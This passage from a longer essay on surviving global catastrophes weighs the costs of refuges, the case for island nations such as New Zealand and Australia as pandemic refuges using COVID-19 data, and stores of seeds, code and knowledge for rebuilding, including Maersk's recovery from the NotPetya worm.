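A refuge is a very expensive way to save people who are alive today. Suppose a $1 billion refuge holds 100 people for 20 years and always works. At Hanson's rate of 1 in 500,000 per year, the chance that humanity needs it in that time is 1 in 25,000. It would therefore save an average of 0.004 lives, at a cost of $250 billion per life.

The result is very different if future people count equally. If preventing extinction allows a trillion people to live, the same refuge costs $25 per future life. With the 1 to 10 per cent chance of success that Turchin and Green suggest, the cost is $250 to $2,500. But if Beckstead is right that remote peoples would survive nearly all such disasters, the chance of needing the refuge is much lower than Hanson's figure. If it were 100 times lower, the cost would rise to $25,000 to $250,000 per future life.

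Jebari argues that even people who doubt that future lives count in this way should give the view some weight, because they might be wrong. With so many lives at stake, even a small probability that the view is correct could justify a refuge. Sceptics may reasonably distrust an argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number, because a small error in the probability can then change the conclusion.

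Valuing future generations doesn't favour refuges over other ways to prevent extinction. Beckstead guesses that better biosecurity, stronger controls on nuclear weapons and plans to expand food production quickly would do more than refuges. These measures could also save many people in smaller disasters, so even someone who gives future generations little weight has a reason to fund them.

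## Island nations as pandemic refuges

A country could itself serve as a refuge if it closed its borders when a deadly pandemic began elsewhere and kept functioning. If the rest of the world collapsed, the country's people could help rebuild it. Islands are the obvious candidates because travellers can usually reach them only by ship or plane. Wilson, Boyd and colleagues (2017), in *Can pandemic threats justify border closure for island nations like NZ?*, found that rapid, complete closure would benefit New Zealand in some very severe pandemics, even after counting the disruption to tourism and trade.

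The International Health Regulations, the main global agreement on disease control, generally don't support closing borders. But Matt Boyd, one of the researchers, said in a University of Otago statement that the regulations are not premised on threats to humanity's existence.

### Boyd and Wilson's ranking

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, compared 20 independent island states with more than 250,000 people and no land border. They left out smaller populations, which would lack the range of specialists needed to rebuild an industrial society. They gave each country an average score between 0 and 1 across nine areas covering its location, population, resources and society. Only three countries scored above 0.50, according to ScienceAlert.

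Boyd and Wilson used 14 indices for a revised ranking in *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021). The same three countries stayed on top, followed by Japan and Cuba. The table adds strengths and weaknesses, mostly from *Resiliency Examples to Global Catastrophic Risk among Island Jurisdictions* by Wilson and Ragnarsson and *No Place to Hide?* by Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026).

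| Country | First score | Revised score | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.71 | 0.71 | Large surplus of food and energy | Depends on trade, and its US alliance may make it a nuclear target |
| New Zealand | 0.68 | 0.64 | Exports food, and most electricity is renewable | Small industrial base, and all diesel is imported |
| Iceland | 0.64 | 0.58 | Plentiful fish, and nearly all electricity is renewable | Very small economy that depends heavily on trade |

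Averaging a country's scores can hide a fatal weakness. A country that scored 1.0 for food and 0.2 for fuel would get the same 0.6 as one that scored 0.6 for both, but its tractors might run out of fuel within months. The first ranking also left out how quickly each government could close its borders, a gap Boyd and Wilson acknowledge.

### Smaller islands

In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green describe their ideal island as thousands of kilometres from any large settlement, with no airport and a population of 100 to 1,000. It also has fertile land, fresh water, a harbour and high ground. There may be a million islands in the world, but Turchin and Green think few meet these requirements, and they compare 15 of the most promising.

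One of Turchin and Green's favourite refuges is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean. It is about 3,000 kilometres from Réunion, and the return voyage takes 28 days. The main island has sheep, fresh water and sheltered inlets, but its only residents are about 45 people at a scientific station. That is below Turchin and Green's minimum, so the island would need more settlers before a catastrophe. It also has no large trees, so survivors who had lost their ships might never be able to leave.

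Remote islands are still vulnerable. Migrating birds could bring influenza, and a ship could bring infected people months after the catastrophe. Tsunamis, hurricanes and volcanic eruptions could destroy a small settlement, and a modest fall in global temperature could cover islands near the poles with ice. Turchin and Green therefore see islands as protection against long but fairly weak catastrophes, and suggest adding a bunker or a submarine for short, intense ones.

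### The 1918 influenza

Turchin and Green report that New Caledonia and American Samoa had no deaths from the 1918 influenza because of effective quarantine. In neighbouring Western Samoa, about a fifth of the population died after New Zealand, which governed it, let an infected ship dock there in November 1918.

The two Samoas had similar people and climates, so quarantine probably explains most of the difference. But everyone who came to American Samoa in 1918 arrived by sea, on voyages long enough for many infected passengers to fall ill before landing. A modern government would also have to deal with airports and far more of its own citizens abroad.

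### Closed borders during COVID-19

Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan explicitly aimed to keep COVID-19 out or eliminate it. Over 2020 and 2021, they averaged 2.1 fewer age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 people than normal, while other countries averaged 166.5 more, according to a 2025 briefing by Boyd, Baker and colleagues for New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC). *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2024) found that deaths could fall below normal because the restrictions also suppressed other infections.

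These averages probably overstate the effect of borders. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not elsewhere, and even on islands the link weakened considerably when the researchers adjusted for government corruption. Well-run countries may have been better at other measures too, such as testing and quarantine. Iceland and Japan also had fewer deaths than normal, though neither is among the five countries with an explicit elimination strategy. Boyd and Wilson worked on this study, so it isn't an independent check on their proposal.

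The researchers found no consistent link between strict borders and economic growth. *A proactive Covid-19 response associated with better health and economic outcomes* (Summers, Kerr and colleagues, 2025) concluded that elimination could produce better health and economic results among high-income island countries. Both findings are weak evidence about a pandemic that destroys a country's trading partners, because closed countries could still sell their exports and buy fuel during COVID-19.

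### China and Western Australia

*Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022), which the Society for Risk Analysis article mentioned earlier describes, argues that a refuge need not be an island, or even a country. The table gives the paper's figures per 100,000 people for 18 January 2022, when the Omicron variant was spreading through most of Australia but Western Australia's borders were still closed.

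| Place | Official cases | Official deaths | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Western Australia | 49 | 0.3 | Not given |
| New Zealand | 307 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Australia as a whole | 5,590 | 10.6 | 10.8 |
| Iceland | 13,724 | 12.1 | 18.3 |
| Japan | 1,505 | 14.6 | 56.1 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 7,217 | 228.4 | 339.9 |
| United States | 19,553 | 254.9 | 298.5 |

China's official case count is almost certainly too low. One estimate of the true rate is 1,358 per 100,000, nearly 150 times the official rate but still about a seventieth of the estimated American rate.

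The table also provides a rough test of the ranking. Of the ten island nations that Boyd and Wilson rated most highly in 2021, the top four had the lowest estimated death rates. But Trinidad and Tobago, also in the top ten, had a higher estimated death rate than the United States, so being an island did not guarantee a low death rate.

Baum and Adams distinguish closed refuges, which allow no contact with the outside world, from open refuges, which allow some. China and Western Australia were both open refuges and traded throughout. Mining makes up 47 per cent of Western Australia's economy, and the state produces more than half of Australia's exports. It was the only Australian state whose economy grew in 2019–20. Its tourism industry suffered and pressed for reopening, so the same policy would have been much harder to sustain in a region that depended mainly on tourism.

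Western Australia and China kept infections down by very different means. Western Australia could rely on remoteness, strict quarantine and popular support for a hard border. China, with a land border of more than 22,000 kilometres, had to suppress repeated outbreaks. After two people carrying the virus crossed from Myanmar, officials tested more than 280,000 residents.

These cases show that a refuge need not be an island, but not that geography is unimportant. Desert and distance make Western Australia almost an island, and few governments could impose restrictions as severe as China's. Baum and Adams suggest that being an island may not be particularly important, but that seems too strong, given that longer closures were associated with fewer deaths only on islands.

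### What happened after reopening

Western Australia opened its border on 2 March 2022, after cases had begun to rise. Baum and Adams still count the border closure as a success because it lasted until most people had been vaccinated. In Australia as a whole, the move to living with the virus led to widespread infection and substantial excess deaths. The Burnet Institute's *Mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic in Australia* (2025) reports that these excess deaths were continuing.

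New Zealand's excess deaths also rose in 2022 and 2023, closely matching its confirmed COVID-19 deaths, but its total for the pandemic remained among the lowest in the world. The NZ Herald reports that, of four "zero-COVID" territories in a Hong Kong study, only New Zealand kept excess deaths low after changing policy.

China's lockdown of Shanghai in spring 2022 was strict enough to cause food shortages. The government did not drop its controls until December, and the virus then spread through most of the country within weeks. Most outside estimates of deaths over the next two months are between one and two million, or roughly 70 to 140 per 100,000 people. That is well below the American rate in the table but far above China's own rate until then.

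A closed country therefore needs a way to reopen safely, which Baum and Adams call the "refuge endgame". During COVID-19, vaccines made this possible, and the countries that developed them were still functioning. If such countries collapsed, a refuge would have to develop its own vaccine or wait for the disease to die out elsewhere. China could probably develop one. Australia has some vaccine production, but a smaller island might have to stay closed indefinitely.

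Baum and Adams think a pathogen as contagious as Omicron might get into any refuge that still had contact with outsiders. The "wildfire" pathogen that Gopal and colleagues describe would be at least as contagious, but it would also be so deadly that people might accept much stricter controls than they did against Omicron, when most of them were vaccinated.

### Late detection and returning citizens

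All of this assumes that somebody notices the disease in time. A stealth pandemic, which spreads before causing serious illness, would be a much greater problem for a country than for a small crew. In the earlier example of an infection that doubles every month, a crew of 155 that entered a refuge in month 15 would almost certainly be uninfected. But if the infection were spread evenly around the world, about 20 of New Zealand's 5.3 million people would already have it, and about 700 would by month 20.

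Remote countries would probably have fewer cases than this at first. In early COVID-19 data, the virus took longer to reach islands that had fewer visitors and were further from the nearest landmass, according to Newswise. The plan could still work with a few cases, since New Zealand and China both eliminated outbreaks. But they had a test for the virus, and governments wouldn't be able to trace a disease that nobody knew about.

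Citizens abroad are another weakness. Boyd and Wilson originally proposed closing the border completely, and one of them told North & South that they had not foreseen a system for quarantining arrivals. They had considered only how to send stranded foreigners home. A democracy may find it very hard to abandon its citizens overseas, especially if they face a disease that kills one person in five.

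Quarantine can work extremely well. Wilson and Ragnarsson report that Howard Springs, a dedicated quarantine facility in Australia's Northern Territory, had no failures. But an open refuge has to succeed every time or stamp out each failure quickly. Suppose quarantine contains 999 of every 1,000 infected arrivals. After 1,000 infected arrivals, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one infection has escaped. Admitting fewer people or quarantining them for longer would reduce this risk.

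Some people might come without permission. Turchin and Green note that New Zealand has weak air defences and suggest blocking its runways to stop large planes from landing.

### Fuel, medicines and digital systems

A country could keep the disease out and still collapse for lack of imports. New Zealand grows far more food than it needs, but its farms depend on imported seeds, fertiliser, chemicals and machinery, and all their diesel comes from abroad. Wilson and Ragnarsson mention at least one factory that makes oil from local canola and might switch to making biodiesel. Medicines would also be a problem, though Australia makes some generic drugs and grows the poppies for 37 per cent of the world's legal morphine.

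One shortage can cause others. In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, Boyd and Wilson (2022) warn that the loss of trade could lead to rapid social breakdown in New Zealand, which has a precarious energy supply and can't make some essential components. Their warning should also apply to a pandemic that stopped trade, although the country's harvests would then be normal.

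Even after an island nation closes its border to people, a worm could reach it through the undersea cables that its banks, hospitals and power companies rely on. Cutting the cables might keep the worm out, but it would also cut off any service that runs on computers abroad. The closed border might also make the country unusually vulnerable, because it would have fewer ways to get replacement parts or foreign engineers.

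Jehn and colleagues suggest keeping the ability to run the electricity grid by hand, as Ukraine did after Russian attacks. Older grids are more likely to allow this. Low reliance on digital technology helps for the same reason, but it conflicts with the wealth and industry that help in other disasters. They reviewed 152 documents and found no place resilient to every kind of global catastrophe. Australia does best across the widest range, though it would still need continued trade. This support for the ranking is only partly independent, because Boyd co-wrote the review and it draws on his earlier work.

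### Preparing a country in advance

Some of the preparations Boyd and Wilson recommend are fairly modest, such as rehearsing rapid border closure, stockpiling medical supplies and building communications that work without the normal grid. They also suggest that New Zealand and Australia plan together, which makes sense because New Zealand could export food and Australia could provide fuels, minerals and medicines. This trade would require each country to trust the other's quarantine.

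Official planning has centred on the lessons of COVID-19. In October 2025, PHCC expected New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry to submit the second phase of its report in February 2026 and the government to then prepare a response. PHCC wanted future plans to favour elimination in severe pandemics where feasible. A plan for a refuge would also have to cover how the country would feed itself and maintain its machinery if shipping never resumed.

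### A country or a bunker

A working country could rebuild much more than a small bunker. Turchin and Green think New Zealand alone might maintain roughly mid-20th-century technology, without an advanced computer industry, and repopulate the Earth within several centuries. If New Zealand's population grew by 3 per cent a year, it would reach 8 billion in about 250 years. A submarine crew of 155 would take about 600 years at the same rate, and growth that fast is much less plausible for a group without hospitals or industry.

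The difference in skills matters more than the difference in time. New Zealand would start with universities, power stations and people who know how to run them, while the crew's descendants would have to recover most of that knowledge from whatever they had brought. China could preserve even more, and Baum and Adams think its survival would almost certainly prevent the collapse of civilisation.

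An island country costs far less to prepare than a bunker, since its people and infrastructure are already there. The preparations would also help in ordinary pandemics, as a bunker rarely would. But millions of people depend on one another and on thousands of imported products, and they cannot all live in isolation before anyone raises the alarm. A small sealed refuge is therefore more likely to escape a disease that spreads unnoticed, while a country is the better choice against one that people recognise early.

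## Stores of knowledge, seeds and software for rebuilding

Survivors would rebuild faster if they didn't have to rediscover everything, so several groups have stored seeds, software and written knowledge for them, or have proposed to. The time savings are hard to estimate because nobody has ever had to recover from a worldwide loss of industry. A theoretical model from 2026 is one attempt to quantify them.

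### A model of collapse and recovery

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten imagined societies over 1,000 years. Each society starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. It stays collapsed for some years (the recovery delay), then regains part of its original stock (the recovery fraction). Its duty cycle is the share of the 1,000 years in which it functions.

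If no disaster strikes, a society that has recovered functions for

recovery fraction × original stock ÷ yearly use

years before it collapses again. The table compares two of the societies, neither of which faces random disasters.

| | Living with the Land | Ouroboros |
|---|---|---|
| Original stock | 600 | 800 |
| Yearly use | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Years until first collapse | 240 | 615 |
| Recovery delay | 100 years | 70 years |
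| Recovery fraction | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Years of activity after each recovery | 24 | 215 |
| Average duty cycle in the simulations | 38% | 87% |

Living with the Land functions for 240 years, then alternates between 100 years of recovery and 24 years of activity. Six cycles fit into the remaining 760 years, so it functions for 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years, or 38 per cent of the time. Ouroboros does better partly because it has more resources and uses them more slowly. If Living with the Land kept its own resources and habits but had the delay and recovery fraction of Ouroboros, it would function for about 65 per cent of the time.

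These percentages are not forecasts, because Blanco and colleagues chose the numbers to fit a story about each society, and they state that the values for collapse and recovery don't come from observation. Some of the choices are odd. For example, Living with the Land is supposed to be a low-impact society, but it uses resources faster than any of the others.

Blanco and colleagues conclude that the recovery fraction and the rate of resource use usually matter most, but the delay can matter just as much. By the model's equations, raising the recovery fraction of Living with the Land to 0.8 would increase its duty cycle to 70 per cent, while cutting its delay to five years would increase it to about 87 per cent.

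They suggest that "recovery kits" of essential knowledge would raise the recovery fraction, and that making the kits easier to understand would shorten the delay. Both suggestions are plausible, but the model doesn't test them. Its recovery fraction is a share of resources, and stored knowledge can't replenish resources such as oil. The model has a separate number for the share of technology that survives a collapse, but this has almost no effect on the results because technology in the model never affects resources or the length of the delay. The case for storing knowledge therefore depends on what particular stores contain and whether survivors could use them.

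### The Svalbard Global Seed Vault

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault lies under permafrost inside a mountain on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen. It opened in 2008 and held 1,401,285 seed samples in June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). The samples are duplicates that genebanks (institutions that conserve seeds) send in case they lose the originals. The *Annual Progress Report 2025* from NordGen, the Nordic genebank that runs the vault, records 131 depositors and 6,521 species.

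ICARDA, an agricultural research centre, has made nearly all the withdrawals from the Svalbard seed vault. It lost access to its genebank near Aleppo during the Syrian civil war, and took out about 116,000 samples in 2015, 2017 and 2019 to grow new collections in Lebanon and Morocco. It has since deposited seeds in the vault again. The vault worked as intended, but ICARDA still had trained staff, fields and air transport.

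The vault needs maintenance. In May 2017 newspapers reported that water had flowed into its entrance tunnel after unusually warm, wet weather the previous autumn. The water froze before it reached the seeds, and Norway later rebuilt the tunnel to keep water out. Electric refrigeration holds the seeds at −18°C. If the power failed permanently, the permafrost would still keep them slightly below freezing for a long time, but they would age faster. NordGen notes that some of the seeds are already getting old and that genebanks will have to replace them.

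Survivors could plant the vault's seeds without machinery, but the first year's harvest would be too small to feed them. A sample typically contains about 500 seeds. If each wheat seed produced 30 more every year, three harvests would turn one sample into 13.5 million seeds, enough to sow roughly four hectares. Most survivors would find seed sooner on farms and in grain stores. The vault would be more useful later, when plant breeders needed varieties that tolerate drought or resist a new disease.

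Finding the right variety would also take some preparation, because the catalogue is an online database. NordGen has attached film labels with data about the samples to all boxes deposited from 2008 to 2023. People would still need to know that the vault existed and have a ship to reach Spitsbergen.

### Source code in an Arctic mine

The Arctic World Archive is in an abandoned coal mine next to the Seed Vault. It has stored digital records since 2017, including archives from the Vatican, according to the World Economic Forum's *This secret vault stores humanity’s most valuable knowledge* (2019). Its best-known deposit comes from GitHub, the website where programmers share code. GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault* describes 188 reels of film that hold a copy of every active public project on the site as of 2 February 2020. GitHub intends the reels to last 1,000 years.

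Most of the film stores data as tiny square codes similar to QR codes. GitHub (2020) put a guide in five languages on every reel, and warned in it that decoding the data without computers would be "very tedious and difficult" (quoted by IFLScience). A person decoding one byte per second would need about 28 hours for a small program of 100,000 bytes, and more than 600,000 years for the first deposit of about 21 trillion bytes.

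GitHub therefore added the Tech Tree, a collection of works on computers and the technologies behind them, most of which people can read directly from the film. It also includes the text of Wikipedia in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi and Spanish, according to GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* (2022).

The source code seems much less useful for recovery than the Tech Tree. People without computers couldn't run it, and people with computers could probably find copies of common programs nearby. The archive also leaves out private software, which probably includes most of the programs that control power stations and factories. Anyone who installed the 2020 versions would lack all later security fixes, which would be dangerous if a worm were still active.

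### A printed manual

Dartnell's book *The Knowledge* (2014) is a far simpler store. Blanco and colleagues describe it as a detailed attempt to set out the minimum knowledge needed to rebuild an industrial society from scratch. It covers farming, materials, medicine, power generation and communication.

Anyone who knows the language of a printed book can read it without electricity. Books are also much easier to reach than a mine in the Arctic, since copies are already in homes and libraries in many countries. Losing most copies would matter little if each group of survivors still had one nearby.

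A single volume can explain how a generator works but can't include everything a factory would need to build a modern one. It may be most useful for telling people what is possible and what to attempt first. Knowing that microbes cause disease, for example, would let survivors prevent many deaths with soap and boiled water, long before they could make antibiotics.

### A record on the Moon

*A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, 2022) proposes a data store for people who already live on the Moon. Engineers would load it with data before launch and keep it up to date by laser from Earth. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would also preserve a record of the events that led to a disaster.

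| Contents | Quantity | Size in terabytes (trillions of bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 30 million | 60 |
| Journal articles | 84.5 million | 84.5 |
| Films | 540,000 | 1,080 |
| Images of the Earth | The latest month | 750 |
| Genetic information | Catalogued species | 8,700 |

Books and articles take up little more than 1 per cent of the total. In a NASA demonstration, a laser link carried data from lunar orbit to Earth at 622 megabits a second. A link to the Moon at that rate would need about three weeks of continuous transmission to send all the books and articles. The demonstration's own link towards the Moon ran at about 20 megabits a second, so it would need nearly two years. Even the slower link could keep up with new books, articles and films, though neither could carry the full stream of satellite images.

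Ezell and colleagues argue against relying on archives on Earth because a severe enough disaster might reach even remote sites, and survivors might not know that an archive existed. A record for lunar settlers avoids both problems, and it doesn't have to last millions of years because the settlers could repair it.

But the settlers would need working computers to read the record, and people on Earth could get the data only if the settlers sent it. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that recovery would depend on whether the settlement could support itself, and Turyshev thinks nobody can yet predict whether it could. Ezell and colleagues also hope that future people could use the genetic information to reconstruct lost ecosystems. That would require producing a living plant or animal from a data file, whereas a farmer can plant a seed from Svalbard directly.

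### Restarting computers after a worm

A destructive worm can erase every copy of a program or file it can reach over the network, including backups. People then need clean software that was offline during the attack, and clean machines to install it on. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost every clean copy of one essential system after the NotPetya worm struck in June 2017.

Maersk took six to eight hours to shut down its network, according to *#Infosec2025* (2025), Infosecurity Magazine's report of a talk by the company's former security chief, Adam Banks. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in Maersk's Copenhagen office still worked. Microsoft broke the worm's encryption, but staff would have had to unlock each machine separately, so Banks decided to rebuild everything that ran on Windows.

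Many of Maersk's backups had survived because the worm didn't infect its storage network, but their index was on an infected server. Maersk had also lost its working copies of Active Directory, which records a company's users and computers and controls who can log in to what. Without it, restored files would be of limited use because nobody would have permission to open them.

One copy survived by chance because a 48-hour power cut in Lagos had taken a server offline before the worm could reach it. The local administrator removed the hard drive, and the company jet flew him and the drive out of Nigeria. The security company Semperis instead places the server in Accra, Ghana. Banks estimated that the drive saved as much as four weeks.

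To set up clean computers, Maersk needed to get a fresh version of its software to offices around the world. It couldn't buy enough USB sticks in one place, so it sent the software over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte to their local offices, where people copied it onto sticks. Sales and support staff learned to install it, which freed the engineers for harder work. Banks said that 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined his team of 2,000.

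The often-repeated figure of ten days covers only part of Maersk's recovery from the NotPetya cyberattack. Shepherd's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* reports the chairman's statement that the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in that time. Systems at its shipping terminals took two weeks to fix, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017). Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* puts the full rebuild at five weeks, and Banks said that the business was not completely back online for three months. In the meantime, employees did much of the work by hand, and shipping volume fell by only about 20 per cent.

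Maersk recovered this quickly because it still had telephones, flights, new equipment and thousands of outside engineers. A worm that hit every large company at once would take away most of that help, and a lone hard drive in Lagos would be much harder to collect during a worldwide blackout.

Offline copies would therefore be even more important after a global attack, and each organisation would need its own. Maersk's experience suggests keeping the installation software, the directory and the index of backups offline, along with a paper list of telephone numbers. Banks had his assistant write out such a list during the crisis. Andy Powell, another Maersk security chief, said that the nine days it took to restore Active Directory were "not good enough" and that companies should aim for 24 hours, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate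 in 2017*.

Restoring from an offline copy can still fail. If the worm lay dormant for a month before it attacked, recent copies might contain it, so an organisation needs copies of several ages. The worm may also reinfect a clean machine as soon as the machine rejoins the network, unless someone has fixed the flaw that let the worm in. Fixing that flaw might not stop an adaptive worm like the Toronto one, which could look for another.

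### Whether information is what survivors would lack

The main objection to all these stores is that a lack of skills, tools and institutions would probably limit recovery more than a lack of information. Blanco and colleagues distinguish between knowing that something is a bicycle and knowing how to ride it. Writing conveys the first much more easily than the second.

Hong and colleagues' trial of laboratory novices supports this objection. Its participants had equipment, materials and the internet, but only about 6 per cent completed the core tasks in eight weeks. Survivors would have worse information and less equipment, and would also have to grow food. But Maersk's sales staff quickly learned to set up computers. Written instructions seem to work best for simple tasks, especially when an expert is there to help.

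How much information is missing also depends on the number of survivors. Suppose one person in 10,000 knows how to repair large transformers. A group of 100 million survivors would include 10,000 of these people, who could teach others, but they would lack copper, factories and a government able to organise the work. A submarine crew of 155, chosen without regard to this skill, would have less than a 2 per cent chance of including even one. The crew would need a manual far more, but would have too few people to build a transformer with it.

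A small group might not be able to use most of an industrial archive until its population had grown for centuries. By then, people might have forgotten where the archive was or how to read its language. Blanco and colleagues compare this to the problem of warning distant generations about buried nuclear waste. One approach is to leave markers that people can understand without other instructions. Another is to teach each generation what the archive is for, much as trained refuge staff would pass on practical skills.

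The objection is weaker for seeds and software. Even an expert breeder can't recreate an extinct wheat variety from memory, and Maersk's engineers knew how to run its network but still needed the drive from Lagos.
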